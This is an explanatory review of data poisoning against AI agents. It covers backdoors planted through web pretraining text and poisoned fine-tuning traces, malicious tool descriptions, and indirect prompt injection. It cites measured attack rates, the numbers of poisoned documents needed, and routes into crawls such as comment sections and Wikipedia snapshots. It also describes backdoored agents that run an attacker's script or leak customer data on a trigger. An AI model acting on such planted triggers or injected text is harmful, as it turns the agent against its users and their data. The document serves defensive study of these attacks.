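# Data poisoning of AI agents through training data, tool descriptions and execution environments

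## AI agents and the three places where they can be poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system in which an adversary tampers with the material the system learns from, so that the system behaves as the adversary wants. The term is older than today's language models, but it now also covers attacks on AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly read their context, call a software tool and read the result. An adversary can turn an agent against its user by tampering with its training data, the descriptions of its tools, or the environment it works in, such as the files and web pages it reads.

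A poisoned agent can run a command on its user's computer or send the user's data to a stranger, whereas a poisoned chatbot produces bad text.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, gives the model tools and runs its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user.

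Very little text is lost between steps. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A sentence that enters at the third step is normally still in the prompt at the thirtieth.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a paper on coding agents, put the loop into symbols. Let cₖ be the context at step k, f the model, θ its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), aₖ the action the model chooses, E the part of the harness that executes it, and oₖ the observation that comes back. Then, with slightly simplified notation:

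aₖ = f(cₖ; θ)

oₖ = E(aₖ)

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

The sign ⊕ means "append". Each attack enters these three lines at a different place. Poisoned training data changes θ. A poisoned tool description is part of the context c from the first step, because the harness puts it there. A poisoned file or web page enters as an observation oₖ when the agent reads it. In all three cases, E executes the resulting action with the harness's privileges, which are often the user's.

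### Tools, their descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is a function that the model can call by name. Its tool description gives the model the tool's name, an explanation and the input format. Codex places these descriptions near the top of the prompt, before the user's request. In Bolin's example, a weather tool from an outside server appears in the same list and form as the built-in tool for running shell commands. But Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command can access, covers only the built-in shell tool, and outside tools have to enforce their own limits.

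Many outside tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, and the company's directory listed over 950 servers. A server can be a program on the user's machine or a remote service run by someone else.

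The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the two parts of the exchange. First, the harness requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns their definitions. Later, if the model picks a tool, the harness sends a call and the server returns a result. The server therefore supplies both the tool description, which arrives before any call, and the tool output, which arrives after one. Malicious text in a description can influence an agent that never calls that tool.

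The specification labels the description field "human-readable", although models read it most often. It also allows a server to change its list of tools over time. Under the specification, a person should be able to refuse any call, and clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional hints, such as whether the tool only reads data) as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Practice is less strict than these rules. In a blog post on annotations, the protocol's maintainers concede that an untrusted server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and that most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A user may therefore approve a tool's description only once, even though the server can rewrite it later. Security writers call a change made after approval a "rug pull".

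### How developers make an agent

An agent's model goes through several rounds of training before the agent reads any tool description, and outsiders can influence some of those rounds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual order for a language model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous quantity of raw internet data. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on a much smaller set of good example responses, and after that they train it on human preferences.

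Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained a small command-line agent from scratch, covering every stage. They pretrained the model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then fine-tuned it on general instructions mixed with examples of tool use in a terminal. Next, they used preference training to teach it to favour the better of two responses. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted shell tasks that a program could check and training strengthened the behaviour that succeeded.

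Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders, because developers scrape public websites and anyone who can publish a page has some chance of contributing to the training data. Hu and colleagues regard the later stages as usually safer, because developers curate that data privately. The NIST taxonomy notes, however, that fine-tuning and preference data may come from large numbers of human contributors, who could include an attacker.

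Developers fine-tune agents on traces, which are recorded sequences of an agent's observations and actions. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace as (o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T), where T is the number of steps. Training on traces teaches the model which action to take after each observation. Developers can take traces from vendors or public repositories, or pay people to demonstrate tasks. Increasingly, they record a strong "teacher" model using websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings.

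Boisvert and colleagues identify three ways to poison this part of the process. A dishonest supplier can sell or give away poisoned traces. A dishonest publisher can release an already poisoned base model, and any developer who downloads it gets the damage along with the abilities. An attacker with no access to the dataset can tamper with the pages and tools that the teacher encounters while its traces are being recorded.

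After the developer deploys the agent, its weights ordinarily stay fixed, so an attacker has to influence it through something it reads, either a tool description or part of its execution environment.

### Two meanings of "environment"

The word "environment" can refer to two things, one before deployment and one after, so each needs its own name. The collection environment is the set of websites and tools an agent uses while developers record its traces for training. The run-time environment is the files, web pages, logs and stored memory that a deployed agent reads while working.

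If an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, a deployed agent that reads the page may follow the instruction. The harm can be serious, but the model itself does not change, and a new session that never opens the page is normally unaffected. However, if the agent saves the text in notes that it consults later, the attack can carry over from one session to the next. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) includes this route in its review of attacks on agents.

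Now suppose that a teacher model reads the same page while a developer is recording. The trace, including the wrong action, enters the fine-tuning set, and training shifts the student's weights so that it is more likely to repeat that action whenever similar text appears. According to Boisvert and colleagues, this persistence distinguishes the attack from a one-off attack. Taking the page down no longer helps, because the student can repeat the action without it. An attacker who tampers with the collection environment therefore needs only the access required for an environment attack, but achieves the effect of poisoning the training data.

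### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

NIST's glossary limits poisoning to attacks that interfere with a model during training. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data. The first targets in computer security were classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In one early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to reject real messages.

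That attack spoiled the filter for everyone, which also made it easy to notice. A backdoor is more selective: it is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The technique dates from 2017, when the BadNets attack taught an image classifier to mislabel any picture that carried a small added patch. For an agent, Boisvert and colleagues define it with a policy π, a rule that turns an observation o into an action, and a trigger t:

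π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π\*(o) otherwise

Here π† is the malicious behaviour and π\* is the normal behaviour, which the agent follows when the trigger t is absent. Hu and colleagues distinguish rare triggers, which an attacker must place somewhere the agent will read, from ordinary text that already occurs in the victim's work. An attacker who uses ordinary text as the trigger needs no access once the model is in use.

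Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, works without any training. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. They compare it to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database runs commands that somebody typed into a form. Their taxonomy calls the injection "indirect" when a third party plants the text in a resource that the model will read. It lists "training data control" as the attacker's capability in poisoning and "resource control" as the capability in indirect injection. Codex labels the items in its prompt by role to indicate how much weight each should carry, but the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledge that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email.

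An injection has to convey what the attacker wants, at least to the model. A trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase because the model's weights already associate it with the attacker's chosen action. Someone who inspects the agent's input therefore has a fair chance of recognising an injection but much less chance of recognising a trigger.

The word "poisoning" has meanwhile come to be used more broadly. By 2024 researchers were studying backdoors in agents, for example in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024). In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs used the phrase "Tool Poisoning Attacks" for malicious tool descriptions in its *MCP Security Notification*. Those attacks don't alter training data, so they are not poisoning under NIST's definition. The programmer Simon Willison discussed them as prompt injection.

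### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent performs the attacker's action. The definition of a trial varies, which can change the rate substantially. Hu and colleagues mainly report the share of prompts on which the attack works at least once in 32 runs, reasoning that a deployed agent will encounter a trigger many times. If an attack worked 5% of the time on every prompt, and the runs were independent, this measure would be 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, so single-run and 32-run rates are not directly comparable.

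Two further rates measure how well hidden an attack is. The task success rate is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. If a poisoned agent still scores well, its owner has no reason to suspect it. The false-trigger rate, which Syros and colleagues use, is the probability that the malicious action appears without a trigger, and a careful attacker wants it near zero.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A high true positive rate means little by itself. Boisvert and colleagues tried one detector that caught every malicious task but also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on one of their benchmarks. False alarms are a bigger problem when malicious items are rare. Suppose one in a thousand of a million documents is poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and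 a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 900 poisoned documents and 9,990 harmless ones, or about eleven false alarms for every poisoned document it finds.

### Five questions for every case

Truong-Le and colleagues drew 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources, and observed that the moment an attacker inserts something and the moment it takes effect often lie far apart, in different components. They therefore recorded the attacker's access, the insertion point, the activation condition and the persistence of each attack separately. Five questions along similar lines make the cases here comparable:

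- What access does the attacker need? Publishing a web page takes much less than supplying a developer with training data, and running a tool server lies somewhere between.
- Where does the malicious content sit? It may be in the weights, in a tool description, or in a file, page or memory entry that the agent reads.
- When does it act? Some attacks work as soon as the harness loads a tool. Others wait for a trigger that may not appear for months.
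- Who could notice it? Candidates include the developer who screens the data, the operator of a tool registry, and the user who approves a call. Each of them sees a different part of the system.
- What removes it? A user can disconnect a server or clear a memory. Bad weights may need retraining or a replacement model.

The last two questions have the least evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack, but the safeguard had been tested against that attack in only 278 of them.

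## Poisoned web text in pretraining

Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach, but it is also the earliest, so anything planted there has to survive all later training to affect an agent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that planted behaviour can survive in chatbots. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. The finished chatbots still produced gibberish on cue, repeated private prompts and favoured products the researchers had chosen. However, a trigger meant to make them comply with harmful requests no longer worked.

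Those attacks could only make a model produce bad text. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the first test of whether poisoned web text can make an agent run an attacker's command.

### From web text to a shell command

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, with poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. In the main experiments, the poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about half a million short documents. All the later stages used clean data: more than 140,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 shell tasks for reinforcement learning. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows nothing about these stages and can only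 add documents to the corpus.

The poisoned documents link a trigger to a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script long after the agent is deployed, so one memorised command gives the attacker lasting control.

Hu and colleagues tested a natural trigger and a planted one. The natural trigger is a type of file path that would already exist on a particular company's machines, so the victim's own request can contain it. The planted trigger is a string of rare characters that the attacker has to supply. After training, the researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, on topics the poisoned documents had not covered.

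With the natural trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the planted trigger, it succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, respectively. These figures allow 32 attempts per request, an important condition discussed in the next part. The file paths in the natural-trigger test were new to the models. Paths copied from the poisoned documents gave almost the same result, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

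Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the malicious command. They never did so on an ordinary test of shell commands, and on the planted-trigger tasks with the trigger removed, they did so in at most 0.06% of single attempts. On the 32-attempt measure used for the success rates above, this comes to at most 1.0% of requests. That is far below 92.7%, but closer to the 2.1% that the planted trigger achieved in the smallest model. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the command.

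The poisoned models also scored about the same as unpoisoned ones on capability tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size. After all the training, the poisoned models got the first word of a shell command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model.

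The clean training stages after pretraining did little to remove the backdoor. Straight after pretraining, the largest models responded to the planted trigger on only 0.4% of requests, because they had not yet learned the chat format used for the requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the rate rose to 13.1%. It was 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor.

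Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned something more like a fact than a habit from the poisoned text. Clean examples show a model how to use its tools but don't contradict the planted fact. This explanation, which neither group tested, would also fit Zhang and colleagues' result, since safety training directly contradicts a habit of complying with harmful requests.

### What "any of 32 attempts" measures

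Each of the 32 attempts is a separate answer to the same request. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and 32 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)³². The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)³²

The formula gives 27.5% if p is 1% and 96.6% if p is 10%, so an attack that fails nine times out of ten can look almost certain to succeed.

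The paper's appendix gives the single-attempt rates. Each figure below is an average over three training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training). The results of the lowest and highest runs are in brackets. The fourth column applies the formula to the average single-attempt rate.

| Trigger | Parameters | Single attempt | Formula | Any of 32, measured |
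|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 20% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 98% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| Natural | 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | over 99.9% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Planted | 0.6 billion | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 3% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| Planted | 1.7 billion | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 12% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| Planted | 4 billion | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 44% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

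The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, in some rows by a wide margin. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for every request. Independence is a reasonable assumption here, because the 32 answers to a request are separate samples from the same model, but p varies between requests. For example, an agent that always runs the command on half of the requests and never on the other half would have a single-attempt rate of 50% and a 32-attempt rate of 50%, because extra attempts add nothing.

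The real agents were in between. Differences between training runs explain only part of the gap. One 1.7-billion-parameter model had a single-attempt rate of 25.7%. For that rate, the formula gives more than 99.9% over repeated attempts, but no model of that size exceeded 83.5%. Some requests must have triggered the backdoor easily and others hardly ever.

For one user making one request, the relevant risk is the single-attempt rate, which is about 50% with the natural trigger in the largest model and about one in 55 with the planted trigger. There is a fair case for the 32-attempt rate, because a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly, but a working agent is more likely to meet 32 different requests than the same request 32 times. If those requests are a random mix, the formula does apply to a given model's average single-attempt rate. For the 4-billion-parameter models and the planted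 trigger, it gives 6% to 73%, depending on the training run. The published 10.5% may therefore understate the risk from a planted trigger that an agent meets in many different tasks.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Half a million documents is a lot for one attacker to slip into a corpus, but an earlier result suggested that far fewer would be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more clean text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect by the rise in perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model).

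The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the corpus hardly does. This contradicts the usual assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. They point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. They saw the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

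Does this carry over to agents that run commands? Hu and colleagues also trained several models on much smaller doses, once each:

| Parameters | Trigger | Clean and poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | Any of 32, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Planted | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Planted | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Planted | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
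| 1.7 billion | Planted | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Natural | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Natural | 100 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, only 0.0005% of the corpus, the agent produced the command on 14 of 1,000 requests (1.4%) when given 32 attempts at each. The rate for a single attempt was 0.07%. The effect is probably real, since the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%. But twenty times as many documents gave a lower rate, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs. With 250 documents, which had been enough to make models produce gibberish, the finished agents never produced the command at any model size or with either trigger.

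Document length alone does not explain the gap, because the two studies used similar amounts of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, about 420,000 tokens in total, and reliably got gibberish. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, but their command almost never appeared.

There are several possible reasons. Gibberish is simple to learn because any random text will do, whereas the agent has to reproduce one exact command, including the address, in a format that the poisoned documents did not use. Souly and colleagues also measured their backdoor during pretraining and did not put the models through the later stages. When they continued training on clean text in the English-to-German experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened. They list agent actions and survival through realistic later training as open questions.

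"A near-constant number of documents" combines two claims: that the number needed does not grow with the corpus, and that it is small. The second clearly fails for agent actions at the sizes Hu and colleagues tested, at least if "small" means 250. The first is still open, and the evidence is mixed. In the table above, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 40-billion-token corpus, but 0.8% in a larger model with 100 billion tokens. Those results should have been close if only the number of documents mattered, but single runs vary too much for this comparison to settle the question. However, in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a model learned to make a malicious tool call depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data, although no model learned to do so from fewer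 than 750 examples.

To settle whether a fixed number of poisoned documents can compromise an agent regardless of corpus size, researchers would need to pretrain models on corpora of several sizes, with the same number of poisoned documents in each and several seeds per size, and then develop every model into a working agent. Until then, it is unsafe to claim that 250 web pages can take over an agent or to assume that larger corpora will dilute the poison enough to make it harmless.

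### Can an outsider reach a training crawl?

Hu and colleagues added their documents directly to the corpus. An outsider would have to publish them on the web and hope they reached the corpus. Someone might delete them first, or a crawler or filter might drop them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious study of this problem. Many image datasets at the time were lists of web addresses from which each user had to download the images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one of those domains could change what later users downloaded. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. They also studied Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy from snapshots taken on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made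 shortly before a snapshot could stay in that snapshot permanently, even if a moderator removed the edit from the live site within the hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, though they thought limits on rapid editing would keep the real figure lower.

The researchers changed nothing themselves, and they looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack but found none. Maintainers of six datasets have since made the attack harder by publishing a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that reveals any change to the file. Checking hashes also excludes many harmless images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the mismatches had innocent causes such as resizing.

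Fingerprints do not help much with general web text because there is no trusted original to compare it against. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Wikipedia now makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of that corpus.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at a route through ordinary websites: public comment sections. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page in Common Crawl would end up in a training corpus, by multiplying three probabilities:

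- The page has to accept comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and found comment sections on 3.4%.
- The comment has to survive when software turns the page into plain text. In a simulation, 71.9% did.
- The page has to pass the filters that developers apply to web text. Using the filters of Dolma 3, they found that 5.5% passed.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often (7.2%), so most rejections were due to the pages themselves rather than the poison. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as another route because Common Crawl does not save their text with the page.

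An attacker who needed 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try to poison roughly 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Getting 2,500 into the corpus would take about 1.9 million attempts. Matching the half-million documents in the main experiments of Hu and colleagues would take nearly 400 million, though a comment holds much less text than one of those documents. The 0.13% is also a share of pages, whereas the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues is a share of tokens, and a comment is usually a small part of its page. An outsider can probably get some text into a real crawl, but nobody has shown that an outsider can insert as much as the 92.7% result required.

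Graf and colleagues may also have overestimated the opportunity for poisoning. They posted comments only on their own test sites, which used default settings, and many real websites block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page does not show. Large AI companies' crawling and filtering may differ from Dolma 3's.

People already try to fill the web with text that models may learn from. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked propaganda operation that has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. There is no known comparable case involving hidden commands for agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and finds no documented incident in which somebody planted a dormant rule,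 activated it later and caused an agent to do large-scale damage.

### Filtering the corpus or checking the action

The obvious defence is to find and remove poisoned documents before training. It helps that developers can tolerate false positives. Dolma 3's filters already discard most of the pages that reach them, so losing another 1% of harmless text would hardly matter.

Filters have to catch nearly all poisoned documents. If a filter caught 99% of half a million, 5,000 would remain, twice the smallest number that had a detectable effect in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. If there were only 2,500 poisoned documents to begin with, the filter would have to find them among many millions.

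A filter would also be unlikely to catch poisoned documents that read like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues compared these with documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent. The imitation conversations are easier to recognise, but their success rate with the natural trigger in the largest model was only 3.2%, against 92.7% for the ordinary prose. The natural trigger makes the poison harder to detect because it puts no strange characters in the document. The gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues should be fairly easy to catch. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter based on perplexity may detect it, while poison in normal English is likely to pass most filters.

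Tests on fine-tuning data support this pessimism. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a trial of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. Nearly all filters also judge each example separately, which is a problem because the effect of poisoned examples can depend on the clean data around them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a set of poisoned examples could fail to install a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task, which helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. Pretraining may differ, but neither study gives much reason to expect that a better filter will solve the problem.

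Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which might remove some poison even though that is not its purpose. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and similar poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims about the world. They did not test planted commands. Rewriting might alter an exact address in a command, but that is a guess. They also suggest measures based on where text comes from rather than what it looks like. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and compare copies of a page over time to find text that strangers have recently added. Website operators could require people to log in before commenting. These measures look more promising than another classifier because they would reduce the amount of poison without anyone having to recognise it,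 but Graf and colleagues did not measure how well they work.

Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about checking what the agent does. Whatever the trigger is, and however the poison got into the corpus, the agent has to issue a command before any harm occurs, and defenders can check that command without knowing the trigger. This is especially useful against the natural trigger, because removing ordinary file paths from users' requests would make the agent useless. Possible safeguards include running commands in a sandbox with few privileges, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and screening each command with a classifier before it runs.

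Their argument is convincing for this attack because the malicious command downloads and runs a stranger's script, which a check can recognise as risky. But they did not test any of these checks on their own agents. Pallakonda and colleagues report the best result. Their monitor caught every malicious call in a fine-tuned agent and flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones, though all the malicious calls were the same command.

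### What the experiments leave open

Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. The rise is clear for the natural trigger but less certain for the planted one, where the ranges for the three model sizes overlap. The largest model in the study has 4 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger, and three sizes are few for such a large extrapolation.

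Graf and colleagues found a different trend. They used poisoned text to make models of up to 1.3 billion parameters prefer one brand over another, and tested them before and after clean fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A brand preference is a different kind of behaviour from a triggered command, which may fully explain the different trend. Still, the result means that the effect of poisoned pretraining does not always grow with model size.

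The agents were also simple, and their reinforcement learning used single-turn tasks. The tests checked whether the command appeared in the agent's answer, not whether it ran, though a second model judged that 98.5% of the natural-trigger commands and 93.7% of the planted-trigger commands would have worked. Commercial developers use far more data in the later stages than Hu and colleagues did, and many add a mid-training phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model reads a larger share of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues left this phase out and do not know whether it would remove the poison or have no effect.

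Finally, the agents learned one fixed command. A backdoor that adapted its action to its machine, or that made a coding agent write subtly flawed software, would be much harder to detect with an action check. It is unknown whether poisoned web text can plant such a backdoor.

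## Poisoned fine-tuning data and the models built on it

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so an attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues used half a million documents to plant a command during pretraining, while in one experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned traces were enough to make a fine-tuned agent leak its users' data. Access is harder to get than in pretraining, because anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker at this stage has to supply the developer with traces, supply the model that the developer starts from, or tamper with the websites and tools used to record the traces.

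Researchers built the first backdoored agents of this kind in 2024. Wang and colleagues, in *BadAgent*, fine-tuned agents on poisoned traces so that a trigger in the user's request or in a tool's output caused a harmful tool call. Yang and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, showed that an agent could take a malicious intermediate step and still give the user the expected answer. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents*, described a model that wrote secure or vulnerable code depending on the year in its prompt, and later safety training did not remove this behavior.

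The agents in the first two papers did short tasks and wrote their actions as ordinary text, so the attack success rates in those papers are a poor guide to current agents. When Syros and colleagues adapted BadAgent's approach to two recent reasoning models, it succeeded in at most 1% of trials on code the models had not seen in training.

### Traces from an outside supplier

Boisvert and colleagues assume that a dishonest supplier mixes poisoned traces with good ones. The supplier knows roughly how the developer will train the agent but does not know the exact settings or see the rest of the data.

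The researchers tested the attack on two benchmarks, using 115 retail tasks from tau-Bench and 165 tasks from WebArena. In tau-Bench, the agent works in customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up records and change orders while following the shop's rules. In WebArena, the agent uses a web browser for tasks such as finding an order in a shop's administration pages.

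The malicious action was a data leak in both cases. When the tau-Bench agent retrieved a customer record containing the trigger, it sent personal data, including the customer's name, address, email and payment methods, to an outside server, then finished the customer's request as usual. When the WebArena agent opened a page containing the trigger, it sent out the text of the user's task. Both leaks require a tool that can send data to an arbitrary address, which the researchers had to add to the web agent. An agent without such a tool, or with a short list of permitted addresses, could not have leaked data in this way, whatever its weights contained.

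For tau-Bench, the researchers trained smaller models on about 4,000 successful traces produced by a 72-billion-parameter model. The attack success rates below are shares of test tasks, so they are more comparable to Hu and colleagues' single-attempt rate than to their 32-attempt rate.

The revised version of the paper, from 2026, gives the attack's results on tau-Bench at very low doses:

| Poisoned samples among about 4,000 | Share | Attack success |
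|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | no effect |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |

Adding 20 poisoned samples raised the backdoor's success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. The attack needed even less poisoned data on WebArena, where it succeeded 99.1% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

These figures do not match the paper's best-known claim, that poisoning as few as 2% of the traces gives over 80% success. The claim appears in the abstract of the first version, from October 2025, and in an appendix to the revised version. It understates the result for WebArena and is wrong for tau-Bench, where poisoning 2% of the traces gave about 1% success. The first version's tables for supplied traces start at 5%, so they cannot confirm or refute the claim. The detailed counts in the revised version are better evidence, and they show that "2% is enough" is misleading unless the benchmark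 is named.

Nor is 100 samples a general threshold. The first version has results for two sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, at higher doses. The researchers trained both on retail traces, then tested them on retail tasks and on airline tasks, which the poisoned traces had not covered:

| Parameters | Poison share | Retail task success | Retail attack success | Airline attack success |
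|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% | 36.8% | – | – |
| 3 billion | 5% | 33.0% | 47.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 billion | 25% | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.8% |
| 3 billion | 50% | 29.6% | 100% | 54.6% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 41.7% | – | – |
| 7 billion | 5% | 35.4% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 7 billion | 25% | 36.5% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 7 billion | 50% | 39.1% | 100% | 98.1% |

With 5% of the traces poisoned, or about 200, the backdoor worked almost every time in the larger model but only half the time in the smaller one. It also carried over to airline tasks in the larger model, but hardly at all in the smaller one. Pallakonda and colleagues' models needed at least 750 examples to learn a different malicious tool call. The number needed evidently depends on the model, the action and the test, and the figure of 100 is best read as proof that it can be low.

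None of the poisoned agents in the table leaked anything when the trigger was absent. Ordinary use would therefore not have exposed the backdoor.

### Does a poisoned agent look better than a clean one?

Boisvert and colleagues argue that improved task performance hides the attack. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and 39.1% after fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned, so a developer who saw only those two numbers would be satisfied with the data.

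But the fair comparison is with the same model after clean fine-tuning, which completed 41.7%. All six poisoned models in the table above score lower than their clean counterparts, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so no single gap is strong evidence, but six in the same direction suggest a small real drop in performance. On WebArena, a 7-billion-parameter model showed no clear drop. It completed 17.5% of tasks after clean fine-tuning and between 16.2% and 18.0% after poisoned fine-tuning.

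The developer rarely has a clean counterpart to compare with the poisoned model, since making one requires data known to be clean. The poisoned model does perform better than the original model, because of the good traces in the fine-tuning data rather than the poisoned ones. A performance test is therefore a weak defence against this kind of poisoning.

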